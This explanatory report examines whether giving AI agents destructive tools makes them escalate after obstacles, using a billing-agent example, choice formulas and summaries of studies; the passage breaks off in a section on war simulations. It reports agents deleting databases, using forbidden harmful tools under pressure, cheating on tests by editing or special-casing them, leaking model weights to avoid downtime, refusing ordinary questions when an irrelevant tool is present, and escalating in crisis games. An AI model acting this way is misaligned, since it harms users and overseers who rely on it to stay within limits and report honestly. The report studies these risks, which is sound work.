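# How the Tools an AI Agent Is Given Affect Whether It Escalates

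## Tools, obstacles and escalation: the question and its terms

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something outside the conversation, such as a customer database or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office work. Many tools only look things up. Others delete records, move money or lock people out of accounts, and a wrong call to one of these can do a lot of damage or be impossible to reverse.

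Agents also run into obstacles, such as a server outage or a manager's refusal, and have to decide what to do next with the tools they have. The question is whether an agent with a very destructive tool is more likely to take severe action then than the same agent without it. An agent can't delete something without the means to do so, but that answers only part of the question.

### How an agent works

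A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a travel receipt, which the company's model Claude can read but can't file without tools.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how tools close that gap. For each tool, a developer writes a name, a description and a specification of the inputs. The developer's software sends this list to the model along with the user's message. To use a tool, the model replies with a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software then runs the operation and sends the output back to the model, which either makes another request or stops.

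So the model never runs anything itself, and software between the request and the operation can always block it. The model also doesn't see the code behind a tool. It must judge how dangerous a call would be from the tool's description, the results of earlier calls and what it learned in training. The wording of a description can matter a good deal. In tests on eight models, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that stating how powerful each tool was cut the rate at which models chose needlessly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points.

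Errors also reach the model as text in a tool's result. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, adopted a rule that errors about invalid inputs should be returned to the model as text, so that it can correct the call and try again without human help. This is convenient, but it leaves the model to interpret the error. "Connection timed out" and "permission denied" are both short messages, but they call for quite different responses.

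### A billing agent

Suppose a company gives an agent six tools for dealing with billing complaints.

| Tool | Effect | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | Changes nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Message a customer | One person receives an email | No recall, though a correction can follow |
| Place a temporary hold | Pauses one charge for a few days | The hold lapses by itself |
| Refund | Sends money to the customer | The company has to ask for it back |
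| Lock an account | The customer loses access to the service | An employee can unlock it; the lost time stays lost |
| Delete an account | Removes the account and its history | Only from a backup, if one exists |

A customer writes that the company is about to charge them twice for the same month. An AI agent tries to look up the charges, but the ledger service that stores them has stopped responding. The agent could wait and try again. It could place a hold on the disputed charge, which doesn't require the ledger, and tell the customer that the matter will take another day. It could also lock or delete the account. Deleting it would stop the second charge, but it would also end all the services the customer was paying for.

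The ledger's dropped connection is an *obstacle*, meaning anything that stops the agent's present approach. It is a temporary failure that doesn't show whether the tool can do the job, and the same call may succeed a minute later. Other obstacles are more informative. If the ledger returns a permission error, somebody has probably decided that the agent shouldn't have access. If the customer wants two accounts merged and no tool merges accounts, the agent lacks a capability, and waiting won't help. A person may also refuse. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that applications always keep a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, so refusals are a normal part of an agent's work.

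*Severity* is how much harm an action can do, judged by its size, its scope and how easily someone can reverse it. Practitioners already use similar criteria. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards agency published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, includes questions about how severe a tool's possible harms are, whether the effects linger or compound, and whether they are reversible. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool low, medium or high by whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

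A *high-impact tool* is one whose effects are large, wide in scope or hard to undo. Account deletion clearly qualifies. Account locking is less clear, because it depends on whether someone is available to unlock the account outside working hours.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has labels for some of this. A tool's developer can mark it as read-only, as destructive or as safe to repeat, and software should assume the worst of a tool with no labels. But nobody guarantees that the labels are true, and a dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The MCP maintainers (2026) also point out that a label on one tool can't capture the risk of a combination. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone, but an attacker can use it to steal data if the same agent can also read web pages the attacker wrote and send messages to the outside world. The risk therefore depends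 on the *tool set*, which is all the tools an agent can call during a task, as well as on each tool in it.

### Two meanings of "escalation"

*Escalation* here means moving to an action more severe than the previous one, or than the task needs. An agent that fails to reach the ledger and then locks the account has escalated. Escalation isn't always a mistake. If a customer has asked the company to erase all their data and milder steps have failed, deletion may be the right next step.

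Research on agents uses "escalation" in two nearly opposite senses. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an agent's switch to a more powerful tool. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses it for handing a decision to a human. This is closer to ordinary office language, where a support worker escalates a complaint by passing it to a supervisor. Frequent escalation is worrying in the first paper and often prudent in the second. To keep the two senses apart, this report uses *referral* to mean pausing and handing the decision to a human or another authorised reviewer.

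In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model of referral, how sure an agent should be before it acts depends on how severe a mistake would be. Let *p* be the agent's probability of being right, *r* the cost of referring, which is the reviewer's time, and *w* the cost of a wrong action. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, because a correct action costs nothing, so referral costs less whenever *p* is below 1 − *r*/*w*. If a mistaken hold costs four times as much as the reviewer's time, the agent should act once it is 75% sure, but if a mistaken deletion costs a thousand times as much, it should be 99.9% sure before deleting.

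Real models don't follow the formula closely. The study gave eight of them prediction tasks, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and estimated the level of accuracy at which each would refer half its decisions. The figure was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which means that Llama would tend to refer decisions even when it was certain to be right. These tasks involved no destructive tools, so the figures don't show how the same models would act if they had a tool that could delete data. They suggest that a company can't guess how readily a model refers decisions from its size or its maker.

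### Three claims that sound like one

"Dangerous tools make agents dangerous" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The opportunity claim is that an agent can't delete an account without a means of deleting it. This is true by definition, but it matters because, as Stein (2026) argues in *How are AI agents used?*, an agent's tendency to misbehave comes from its underlying model, while its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. Agents have already deleted live databases because their tools allowed it.

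An agent may have several means of doing the same thing. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code with the right access tokens. Taking the delete tool away from the billing agent achieves little if the agent can also open a browser and click "delete account" on the company's administration page.

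The selection claim is that when something blocks the agent, it picks the severe tool although a milder one would do. Yang and colleagues define this precisely, using *privilege* (how much access or authority a tool grants) instead of the severity used in the billing example. At any step, let *U* be the set of tools that could complete the task and that the agent has not ruled out. Choosing a tool *h* is over-privileged if *U* contains a tool *l* with less privilege than *h*. When scoring their tests, they count every untried lower-privilege tool as still in *U*.

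The billing agent could stop the second payment by holding the charge or by deleting the account. Deleting the account without first trying the hold is an over-privileged choice, but it would not be if deletion were the only tool that could stop the payment, even if the result were unwelcome. A fair test therefore has to include a milder tool that works, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell a reckless agent from one that had no alternative.

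Privilege and severity usually rise together, but not always. A tool that reads every customer's file gives an agent broad access but changes nothing, while a refund tool with narrow access may still lose the company money.

The tendency claim, the least obvious, holds that merely having the severe tool changes how the agent uses its other tools. Suppose the billing agent never deletes an account, so a log of deletions would reveal no problem. Having the delete tool could still make it lock accounts sooner, retry the ledger once instead of three times, or refer fewer cases to a human.

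Adding a delete tool could change how an agent uses its other five tools, because the model reads the full list of tools before every choice. It could also make the agent more careful overall, for example if the tool's description warns of permanent deletion. Testing for such an effect requires running the same agent on the same task with and without the delete tool, and counting what it does with the other five. Tests of selection usually don't allow this comparison because they offer the severe tool in every case.

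The distinction affects what a company should do. If only opportunity matters, removing the delete tool prevents deletions, including legitimate ones. If selection is the problem, better tool descriptions or training might fix the agent's choices and let it keep the tool. If the tendency claim is true, the tool causes some harm even if the agent never calls it, and the case for *least privilege*, the security rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, is stronger than the usual argument implies.

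### What agents can do in practice

This would be a small worry if agents mostly had tools for reading data. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers (small programs that each offer one or more tools to agents) created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Human checkers agreed with its labels 81% of the time.

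| What the tool does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasons | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Although half of the tools developers publish only read information, action tools rose from 27% of downloads at the start of the period to 65% at the end. Among tools from registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The opportunity claim is hard to apply to these tools, because you can't tell from the name "browser" what the agent can delete.

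Among high-stakes tools, those for payments grew fastest in number. Stein counted 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Other high-stakes tools managed medication, filed taxes and navigated drones. Most action tools served medium-stakes work such as computer administration, and even in high-stakes professions they tended to cover the safer subtasks. For example, medical tools processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

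The stakes ratings are crude, however. They come from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer, so they describe occupations rather than tools. A tool that wipes a production database would get the middling score of the administrator who normally uses it. "Acts" is also a broad category, covering both adding a calendar entry and emptying a bank account.

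The download figures cover only the 3,854 of 19,388 servers that Stein could match to download data, and they omit private tools entirely. They also count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, whether or not an agent ever calls it. This makes them a poor measure of what agents do, but a better, if rough, measure of which tools agents have available, which is what the opportunity and tendency claims concern.

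Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a better guide to what agents actually do. It drew on 998,481 calls that customers' agents made to tools through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude did the classifying, and some of the riskier actions may have been simulations. Still, the two studies together suggest that tools that can change things are common but irreversible actions are rare.

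Although 0.8% is a small share of the sample, it amounts to about 8,000 calls. Human involvement fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic sampled individual calls and could not link them into sequences, so its figures can't show whether an irreversible action followed a failed attempt at something milder. Testing for selection or tendency requires an experiment that controls both the obstacle and the tool set.

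## Why an extra tool could change an agent's choices: the theory

A billing agent that can lock accounts may go a month without locking any, then lock one when the ledger goes down. Since the agent had the lock tool throughout, a theory of how severe tools affect agents must also account for the other tools and the obstacle. Choice theory, which models how people pick from a set of options, has a simple formula that does this.

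### A formula for the billing agent

Give each action *a* a utility *u*(*a*), a number for how strongly the agent favours it at that moment. The probability that the agent takes the action is

P(*a*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*u*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over every action *b* open to the agent. Exp(*u*) is the constant 2.718 raised to the power *u*, so if one action's utility is 1 higher than another's, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to take it. A high utility doesn't mean that the action is a good idea.

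Suppose retrying the ledger has a utility of 1, placing a hold 0.5 and locking the account −1. The exponentials of these utilities are 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 4.74, so the agent locks the account 7.8% of the time. Now suppose the retry and the hold both fail, and their utilities each drop by 2. The lock's exponential is still 0.37, but the total falls to 0.96, so the agent locks the account 38% of the time. If the agent can also refer the case to a human, with a utility of 0.5, it locks the account only 14% of the time.

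| Situation | Retry | Hold | Refer | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools working | 57.4% | 34.8% | – | 7.8% |
| After failures | 38.4% | 23.3% | – | 38.4% |
| After failures, referral available | 14.1% | 8.6% | 63.2% | 14.1% |

These utilities are invented, but the structure doesn't depend on them. The lockout rate depends on the mild options, the obstacle and the lock tool, so a company with too many lockouts could make the ledger more reliable or give the agent someone to ask instead of removing the tool. A rate measured on a day when everything worked may not hold when something fails. In the privilege-label study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, failures raised one small model's needless use of powerful tools from 8% of scenarios to 57%.

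The agent also chooses how much to lower the utility of retrying after a failure. If the failure is temporary, a drop of 2 is probably too large, because a sensible agent would barely lower it. A permission error should lower the utility of retrying, and arguably of locking too.

Small rates add up over a long task. An agent that faces the situation in the first row of the table five times has a 33% chance of locking the account at least once, assuming each choice is independent.

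Adding an option can also change choices outside tool use. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to moral dilemmas that had two answers. People and most language models picked the compromise most often. A test that offers only "give up" and "lock the account" may therefore overstate how much the agent favours locking.

### How literally to take it

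The formula applies literally to language models. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a numerical score to every possible token before picking one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the standard way of turning those scores into probabilities is this formula with one extra parameter, a "temperature" that divides each score and sets how random the choice is. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the model picks the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

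At low temperature, failures can therefore abruptly change what the agent does. With the utilities above, an agent at temperature zero never locks the account while its tools work, but locks it every time if failures lower the utilities of the mild options by 2.1. A developer who saw no lockouts in testing could see one in every run if an outage is slightly worse than those tested.

However, the equivalence holds only for a single token within a single prompt. An agent often writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it calls a tool, and the whole process may not follow the formula. More importantly, adding a tool changes the prompt, which can change all the scores.

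### When a new option changes the old ones

Suppose the company adds the delete tool, with a utility of −3. After the failures, and without referral, the agent deletes the account 4.9% of the time. The new option lowers the probability of every existing option by the same proportion, so lockouts fall from 38.4% to 36.5% and the odds of a lock against a hold stay the same.

The formula allows for the opportunity claim but almost rules out the tendency claim. If merely having the delete tool makes the agent quicker to lock accounts, the formula must be wrong.

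In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out the underlying assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. This is certainly wrong about people. The standard counterexample is a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. Under Luce's rule, if the city added an identical blue bus, the commuter would drive only a third of the time, even though the new bus gives them no reason to drive less. Under the same rule, giving the billing agent a duplicate lock tool with a different name would raise the agent's lockout rate after failures from 38% to 55%.

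People depart from the rule in several ways, some of which would make locking more common and others less. Under the similarity effect, a new option draws choices mainly from similar options, so a delete tool would make locking less common. Under the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, adding an extreme option makes the middle one more attractive because it now looks moderate, as a lock does next to deletion. Under the attraction effect, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines it, adding a decoy, an option plainly worse than one of the originals, makes people like that original more. A lock stops the payment just as deletion does and is easier to undo, so deletion could act as a decoy that makes locking more attractive.

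We can't tell from theory alone whether a delete tool makes lockouts more or less likely. Recent evidence shows that language models do break Luce's rule. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than both. On their scale, 1 means the odds between the original two didn't change, and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.50. Their rankings of the portfolios changed much less than the odds did, so in practice the extra option matters mainly when a model is nearly indifferent. The models gave one-token answers with no reasoning, and those that broke the rule most tended to be the ones most affected by which option came first.

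Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the direction of the change in Jev, a commercial model that sorts text into categories and gives a probability for each. They registered their predictions in advance. Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the right answer and its closest rival, typically by 20% to 70%. An added option resembling the wrong answer reduced the wrong answer's probability, which is the similarity effect. They found no attraction effect and didn't test for the compromise effect.

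They also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, which corresponds to the blue bus. The right answer's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's rule predicted about 0.49. If agents behave the same way, they would mostly use a second lock tool in place of the first.

Jev is not an agent, and its questions had right answers. But an ordinary language model in the same study read all the options in its prompt, much as an agent reads its tool list, and was far less stable than Jev. One extra option typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three.

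More reasoning may not make models less sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models on 140,000 product choices and found that sensitivity to context remained high in frontier models and sometimes grew when they reasoned first. The study varied cues about the purpose of a purchase, not the set of products, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of adding a tool. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the idea that each option has one fixed utility. It found inconsistencies in models' pairwise choices that random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain.

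The length of the tool list also matters. In *ToolMenuBench* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026), agents completed 32.1% of office tasks when they saw every tool and 85.7% when software showed them only the tools needed for the next step. This gap overstates the benefit of a short list, because the software had already identified the next step. The result still shows that a long list full of plausible but wrong tools is a poor default.

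### When the score leaves something out

None of this explains why an agent would favour a severe action. An older argument, made before tool-using language models were common, starts from the agent's goals.

Suppose the company scores its billing agent only on whether disputed charges stop. Holds stop the charges only 90% of the time, because some lapse before anyone reviews them. Deleting the customer's account always stops them. An agent that maximises this score will use holds if it has no delete tool and will delete accounts if it has one. The delete tool raises its average score from 0.90 to 1.00, but customers lose their accounts.

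Giving an agent more actions can never lower the best score it can achieve, because all the old actions are still available. But using the new actions to score higher may worsen outcomes that the score doesn't measure.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this into a theorem. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but limited resources make it impossible to increase all of them at once. A robot is given an objective that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still trade a little of it for more of something the objective rewards.

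Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Overall value rises at first, while easy gains remain, and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the losses have no limit. Roughly, no gain in one attribute can make up for unlimited loss in another, and some attribute the objective doesn't mention must be able to fall far enough. Tools affect the second condition. An agent that can only place holds can't push a customer's account history very low, however hard it optimises, while one with a delete tool can take it to zero. That is an argument for taking the tool away even if nobody can fix the objective. The paper also proposes having the person revise the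 objective at regular intervals, which leaves the robot's powers unchanged. Being able to refer a case gives a billing agent something similar.

The flaw in the objective can be small. In a simple example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a stepping stone earns a twentieth of the reward for the real goal. When reaching the goal means a long wait before the next reward, the best-scoring policy is to stay on the stepping stone.

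Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the idea on agents trained by trial and error in simulations. They wrote nine flawed scoring rules, and in five cases more capable agents did worse at the intended goal. In one of those cases, a self-driving car earned points for high average traffic speed. Small models learned to merge onto the motorway, but larger ones learned to stay stopped on the ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast but stranded the passenger.

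Most of their tests varied the size of the model. The test closest to the question of tools varied how finely a car could adjust its acceleration. Finer control lowered the true reward, as the argument predicts, but the score the agent was pursuing stayed roughly constant, so only half of the predicted pattern appeared. The test also covered only one traffic task, and finer control of an accelerator is quite different from a new tool that does something drastic.

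A bigger difference between these experiments and the billing agent is that Pan and colleagues trained each agent with the actions it would have, so it had thousands of attempts to learn what they were useful for. A language model usually first encounters a company's delete tool in the prompt. It also has no explicit score to maximise, only habits from its training.

Some of those habits do seem to come from incomplete scores. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on mathematics and rewarded only for correct final answers. Because the reward didn't penalize needless tool calls, they became more common during training, eventually by 65%. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, a 7-billion-parameter model made 66.7% fewer calls with no loss of accuracy. The extra calls were wasteful but not severe, though they arose through the mechanism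 the theory describes, in language models with tools.

### The tool list as a hint

An agent may also treat a tool's presence in its list as permission to use it, or as a sign that someone expects it to, much as a new employee given the key to the safe on the first morning would assume that the job involves opening the safe. The agent would then be misunderstanding its job rather than pursuing a higher score at the customer's expense.

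Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, provide good evidence that models read tool lists this way. They asked six models 500 easy questions, with and without a related tool that couldn't help, such as a live weather lookup for a question about weather instruments. Adding the tool reduced the models' accuracy from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in just 7.8% of cases. Many of the lost answers involved no tool call. For example, Flash-Lite correctly named the anemometer without the weather tool, but when the tool was available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

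This is close to the tendency claim, since the tool changed the model's behaviour without being used, but it made the model do less. A billing agent given a delete tool might start treating closing accounts as its job, or it might turn away everyone who asks about anything else. GPT-OSS 20B lost only about one point and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing, so the effect isn't universal. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%, as one would expect if the problem was a misunderstanding.

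More worryingly, Zeng and colleagues also found that leading models given only tools irrelevant to the request still called one about 20% of the time.

### What happens when the tool is off limits

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the company lists the lock tool but tells the agent never to use it. If the agent was taking the tool's presence as permission, a clear ban should correct the mistake. Lockouts should drop to almost zero and stay there even when the ledger fails, because an outage doesn't lift the ban. If the agent is pursuing an incomplete score, the ban affects its behavior only as far as the score rewards obedience. The agent may obey while milder tools work, then use the lock tool when they stop working.

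The choice formula shows how that could happen. Suppose the ban lowers the lock's utility by 2. With everything working, lockouts fall from 7.8% to 1.1%. If failures then lower the utilities of the retry and the hold by 2 as well, the lockout rate returns to exactly 7.8%. A ban that looks effective in testing can therefore lose its effect during an outage, but software that refuses to run the call prevents the lockout however much the agent favours it.

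*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool that always returned an error and a harmful one that would finish the job. The instructions banned the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. Under the heaviest pressure from simulated colleagues and executives, models used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. When asked, they called the harmful tools unsafe more than 99% of the time, so they weren't using them out of confusion.

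That is strong evidence against permission being the full explanation. A model might take urgent messages from executives as permission, but Qwen3-8B used the banned tool in 57.8% of scenarios without such messages. OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2.2%, behaving much more as if the ban were final.

Another result from the same study counts against the incomplete-score explanation. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but left their functions and warnings unchanged, o4-mini's use of them under pressure rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. If an agent chose tools only to finish the task, renaming them should make no difference. Some models apparently rely more on a tool's name than on an explicit warning to judge what is allowed.

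PropensityBench had no version without the ban, so it can't show how much difference the ban made. The privilege-label study is a rough substitute because it ran the same tasks with and without an instruction to avoid powerful tools unless they were essential. The instruction cut GPT-5.2's use of these tools from 16.0% of scenarios to 4.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 77.2% to 53.5%. It didn't reduce Qwen3-8B's use, which went from 70.4% to 71.7%. Both explanations may well be right, and how much each one matters may depend on the model. Measuring the effect of each would require running the same blocked task with the severe tool absent, listed, and listed but forbidden.

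## Experiments that change what the agent can do

No published experiment seems to have made that three-way comparison, or to have added a high-impact tool to an agent's tool set while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have given tools to models that had none, changed the format of models' answers, restricted their access to files, or added a milder option such as quitting. These experiments are relevant to the opportunity, selection and tendency claims, though one is much less relevant than readers would expect from its title.

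### A bank with a $1,000 limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, make the boldest claim, that access to tools causes models to break rules they would otherwise keep. They built a simulated bank whose main rule capped any single transfer at $1,000. A second rule banned splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. They asked two models to move money. Some requests were plain, while others called the transfer an internal correction, required arithmetic first, cited someone in authority or described an emergency.

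Each model received every request in three versions. In the first, it had no tools and could only reply in text. In the other two, it could transfer money and write to a log file, but the bank let forbidden transfers through in one and blocked them in the other. With 50 requests of each kind, there were 1,500 runs.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, unsafe text without tools | Llama 3.1, violations with tools | Mistral 7B, unsafe text without tools | Mistral 7B, violations with tools |
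|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Much of Llama's jump from 0% to 85% reflects the opportunity the transfer tool gave it, because the two columns measure different things. A model without the tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so the text-only version could only detect bad advice.

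In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Mistral gave unsafe answers in 2% to 18% of text-only runs for three of the five kinds of request. In emergencies, the rate was 18% with or without tools. These results contradict their abstract, where they write that both models complied perfectly without tools.

Llama never gave unsafe advice in text, but it broke the rule in 63% of plain requests once it could move money. A model that can state a rule evidently won't always follow it, which fits the PropensityBench finding that models used tools they themselves called unsafe. Llama also broke the rule least often in emergencies, so pressure can't fully explain the violations.

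A fairer test would give one agent a transfer tool that accepts at most $1,000 and another agent the same tool without the cap. Both agents could do the permitted job or cheat by splitting a payment. If the agent with the uncapped tool also split payments more often, that would be evidence for the tendency claim.

Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking violations hides how often agents attempt them. For Llama on arithmetic requests, they report attempts in 82% of cases and completed violations in 41%. The general point is right, but the gap is odd because one version let every forbidden transfer go through. If Llama attempted a violation on 41 of the 50 requests in each version, the attempt rate would be 82% in both. Only the 41 attempts in the permissive version would be completed, and dividing those by all 100 runs would give 41%, so the gap may come from the choice of denominator.

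They don't report what the agents did after a block, which is the result most relevant to the question of obstacles. Both models are also old, with Mistral 7B released in 2023 and Llama 3.1 in 2024, and anyone can download them, so the rates are a poor guide to the agents companies use today.

### Describing an action and taking it

For *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) wrote 94 fictional situations in which a model could protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. In one, the goal is to avoid ten minutes offline, which the model can do by sending the company's confidential model weights to an outside panel. They kept the goal and the harm the same and varied how they presented the situation and how the model could respond, which made the comparison more controlled.

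| How the model met the situation | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Reads a summary, picks one of two letters | 37.5% |
| Reads a summary, describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Reads a summary, makes one tool call | 73.8% |
| Works as an agent, with the messages open and the harmful action pointed out | 45.3% |
| Works as an agent, with the messages open | 25.4% |
| Works as an agent and has to find the messages itself | 2.8% |

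The model could choose or refuse the harmful action in both cases, so the rise from 47.8% to 73.8% wasn't guaranteed by definition. Nor did it come from the model being more decisive, because the harmful share also rose, from 52% to 85%, among responses that clearly did the harm or clearly refused it. This result is better evidence than the bank experiment for the claim that models behave worse when they act through tools.

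But the prompts differed in other ways. The prompt asking for a sentence included the option to "explicitly refuse or escalate", meaning hand the matter to someone else. The prompt asking for a tool call mentioned these options only as status codes for a tool that finishes the task. Some of the increase may therefore have come from making the milder options less prominent. The tool version also included a technical note on how a "semantic target-harm attempt" would count, and it's hard to know how that affected the model's response.

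The model had five general tools, for sending messages, publishing notices, changing settings, updating cases and finishing the task. None was especially severe, and whether a message did any harm depended on its contents and recipient. The experiment is about acting through tools in general, so it can't show what happens when a company adds a dangerous tool to a harmless set.

In the confidential weights example, the tool made no difference. The model chose the harmful action in all ten sentences and all ten tool calls, although it gave the letter for the harmful option a probability below 0.1%. The letter version stated that the recipient was unauthorised, while the model's own sentence mentioned only sending a "checkpoint bundle" to the panel's mailbox. The model may have chosen the harmful action more readily when the harm was not stated, much as innocent tool names increased harmful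 choices in PropensityBench.

The 2.8% rate of harm in the last row of the table doesn't show that realistic agents are safe, because 84% of those runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. Some of these agents presumably never worked out that there was a conflict. The category also includes agents that took a harmless alternative or handed the matter over, which would be good outcomes. Of the runs that ended in harm or refusal, about 18% were harmful. An agent better at reading its inbox could well take the harmful action in more than 2.8% of runs.

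When the model answered with a letter, it was less likely to choose the harmful answer if the harm was more severe, and more likely to if the goal was more important. Added together, these two effects explained 56% of the variation across combinations held out of the analysis. On this evidence, telling an agent that its task is vital makes it somewhat more willing to do harm, whatever the severity.

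The study also casts doubt on Yu and colleagues' explanation of their results, that tools open a path to action separate from the one that produces safe language. When Jaipersaud and Creager had the model answer with a letter before acting, its actions usually matched its answer. It made a harmful tool call 98% of the time after the harmful letter and only 3% of the time after the refusing letter. However, all these figures come from one 2024 model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

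*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested three models on a related question, using 1,040 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair stated the aim directly, and the other expressed it as a series of tool operations. Expressing the aim as tool operations cut refusals from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

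Fraud and discrimination broke down easily into innocent-looking steps, but hate speech did not, because its harm lies in the words themselves. This suggests that the models often failed to notice the harm, rather than noticing it and going ahead because they had tools. A language model confirmed that the two requests in each pair had the same intent, but that intent can be much harder to spot in one request than in the other.

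The users in this study ask for something harmful, whereas the billing agent's customer wants something reasonable and the ledger is down. The study is a reason not to rely on a chatbot's refusals when judging an agent, but it doesn't show that an obstacle would lead an agent to use a severe tool.

### Taking access away

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, come closest to changing only what an agent can do. They gave coding agents tasks in which the written instructions contradicted the automatic tests that check the code. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of realistic software tasks.

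By default, the agents could read and edit the test files. The researchers then tried making the tests read-only and hiding them. Hiding them cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Read-only access avoided most of that loss in performance. It reduced cheating particularly well in Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests.

Blocking edits to the tests worked less well on agents that used other methods. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or changed what "equal" meant so that a wrong answer counted as right. Neither trick requires permission to edit a test, just as the billing agent doesn't need a delete tool if it has a browser.

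Much of the improvement is again true by definition, because an agent can't match a wrong answer it can't see, and in the read-only version the software restored the original tests before scoring. Testing the tendency claim would require checking whether agents with permission to edit the tests also used the *other* tricks more often. The researchers designed the comparison to find a practical safeguard, and it served that purpose well.

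Other test suites include suitable tools but don't vary which ones the agent gets. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) gives agents six tools in each scenario, three that follow the rules and three that are harmful, and either set can apparently solve the problem. This design suits the selection claim, but the harmful tools are always available. Running the same scenarios with only the three compliant tools would be an easy first test of whether the presence of harmful tools changes how an agent uses the compliant ones.

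### Menus that include nuclear war

In simulated international crises, models choose from a fixed menu of actions that runs from peace talks to nuclear attack. These experiments show how models use the mild options while the severe ones remain available.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight fictional nations choose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. Military strength rose in every scenario, although nations could also disarm and disarming had benefits.

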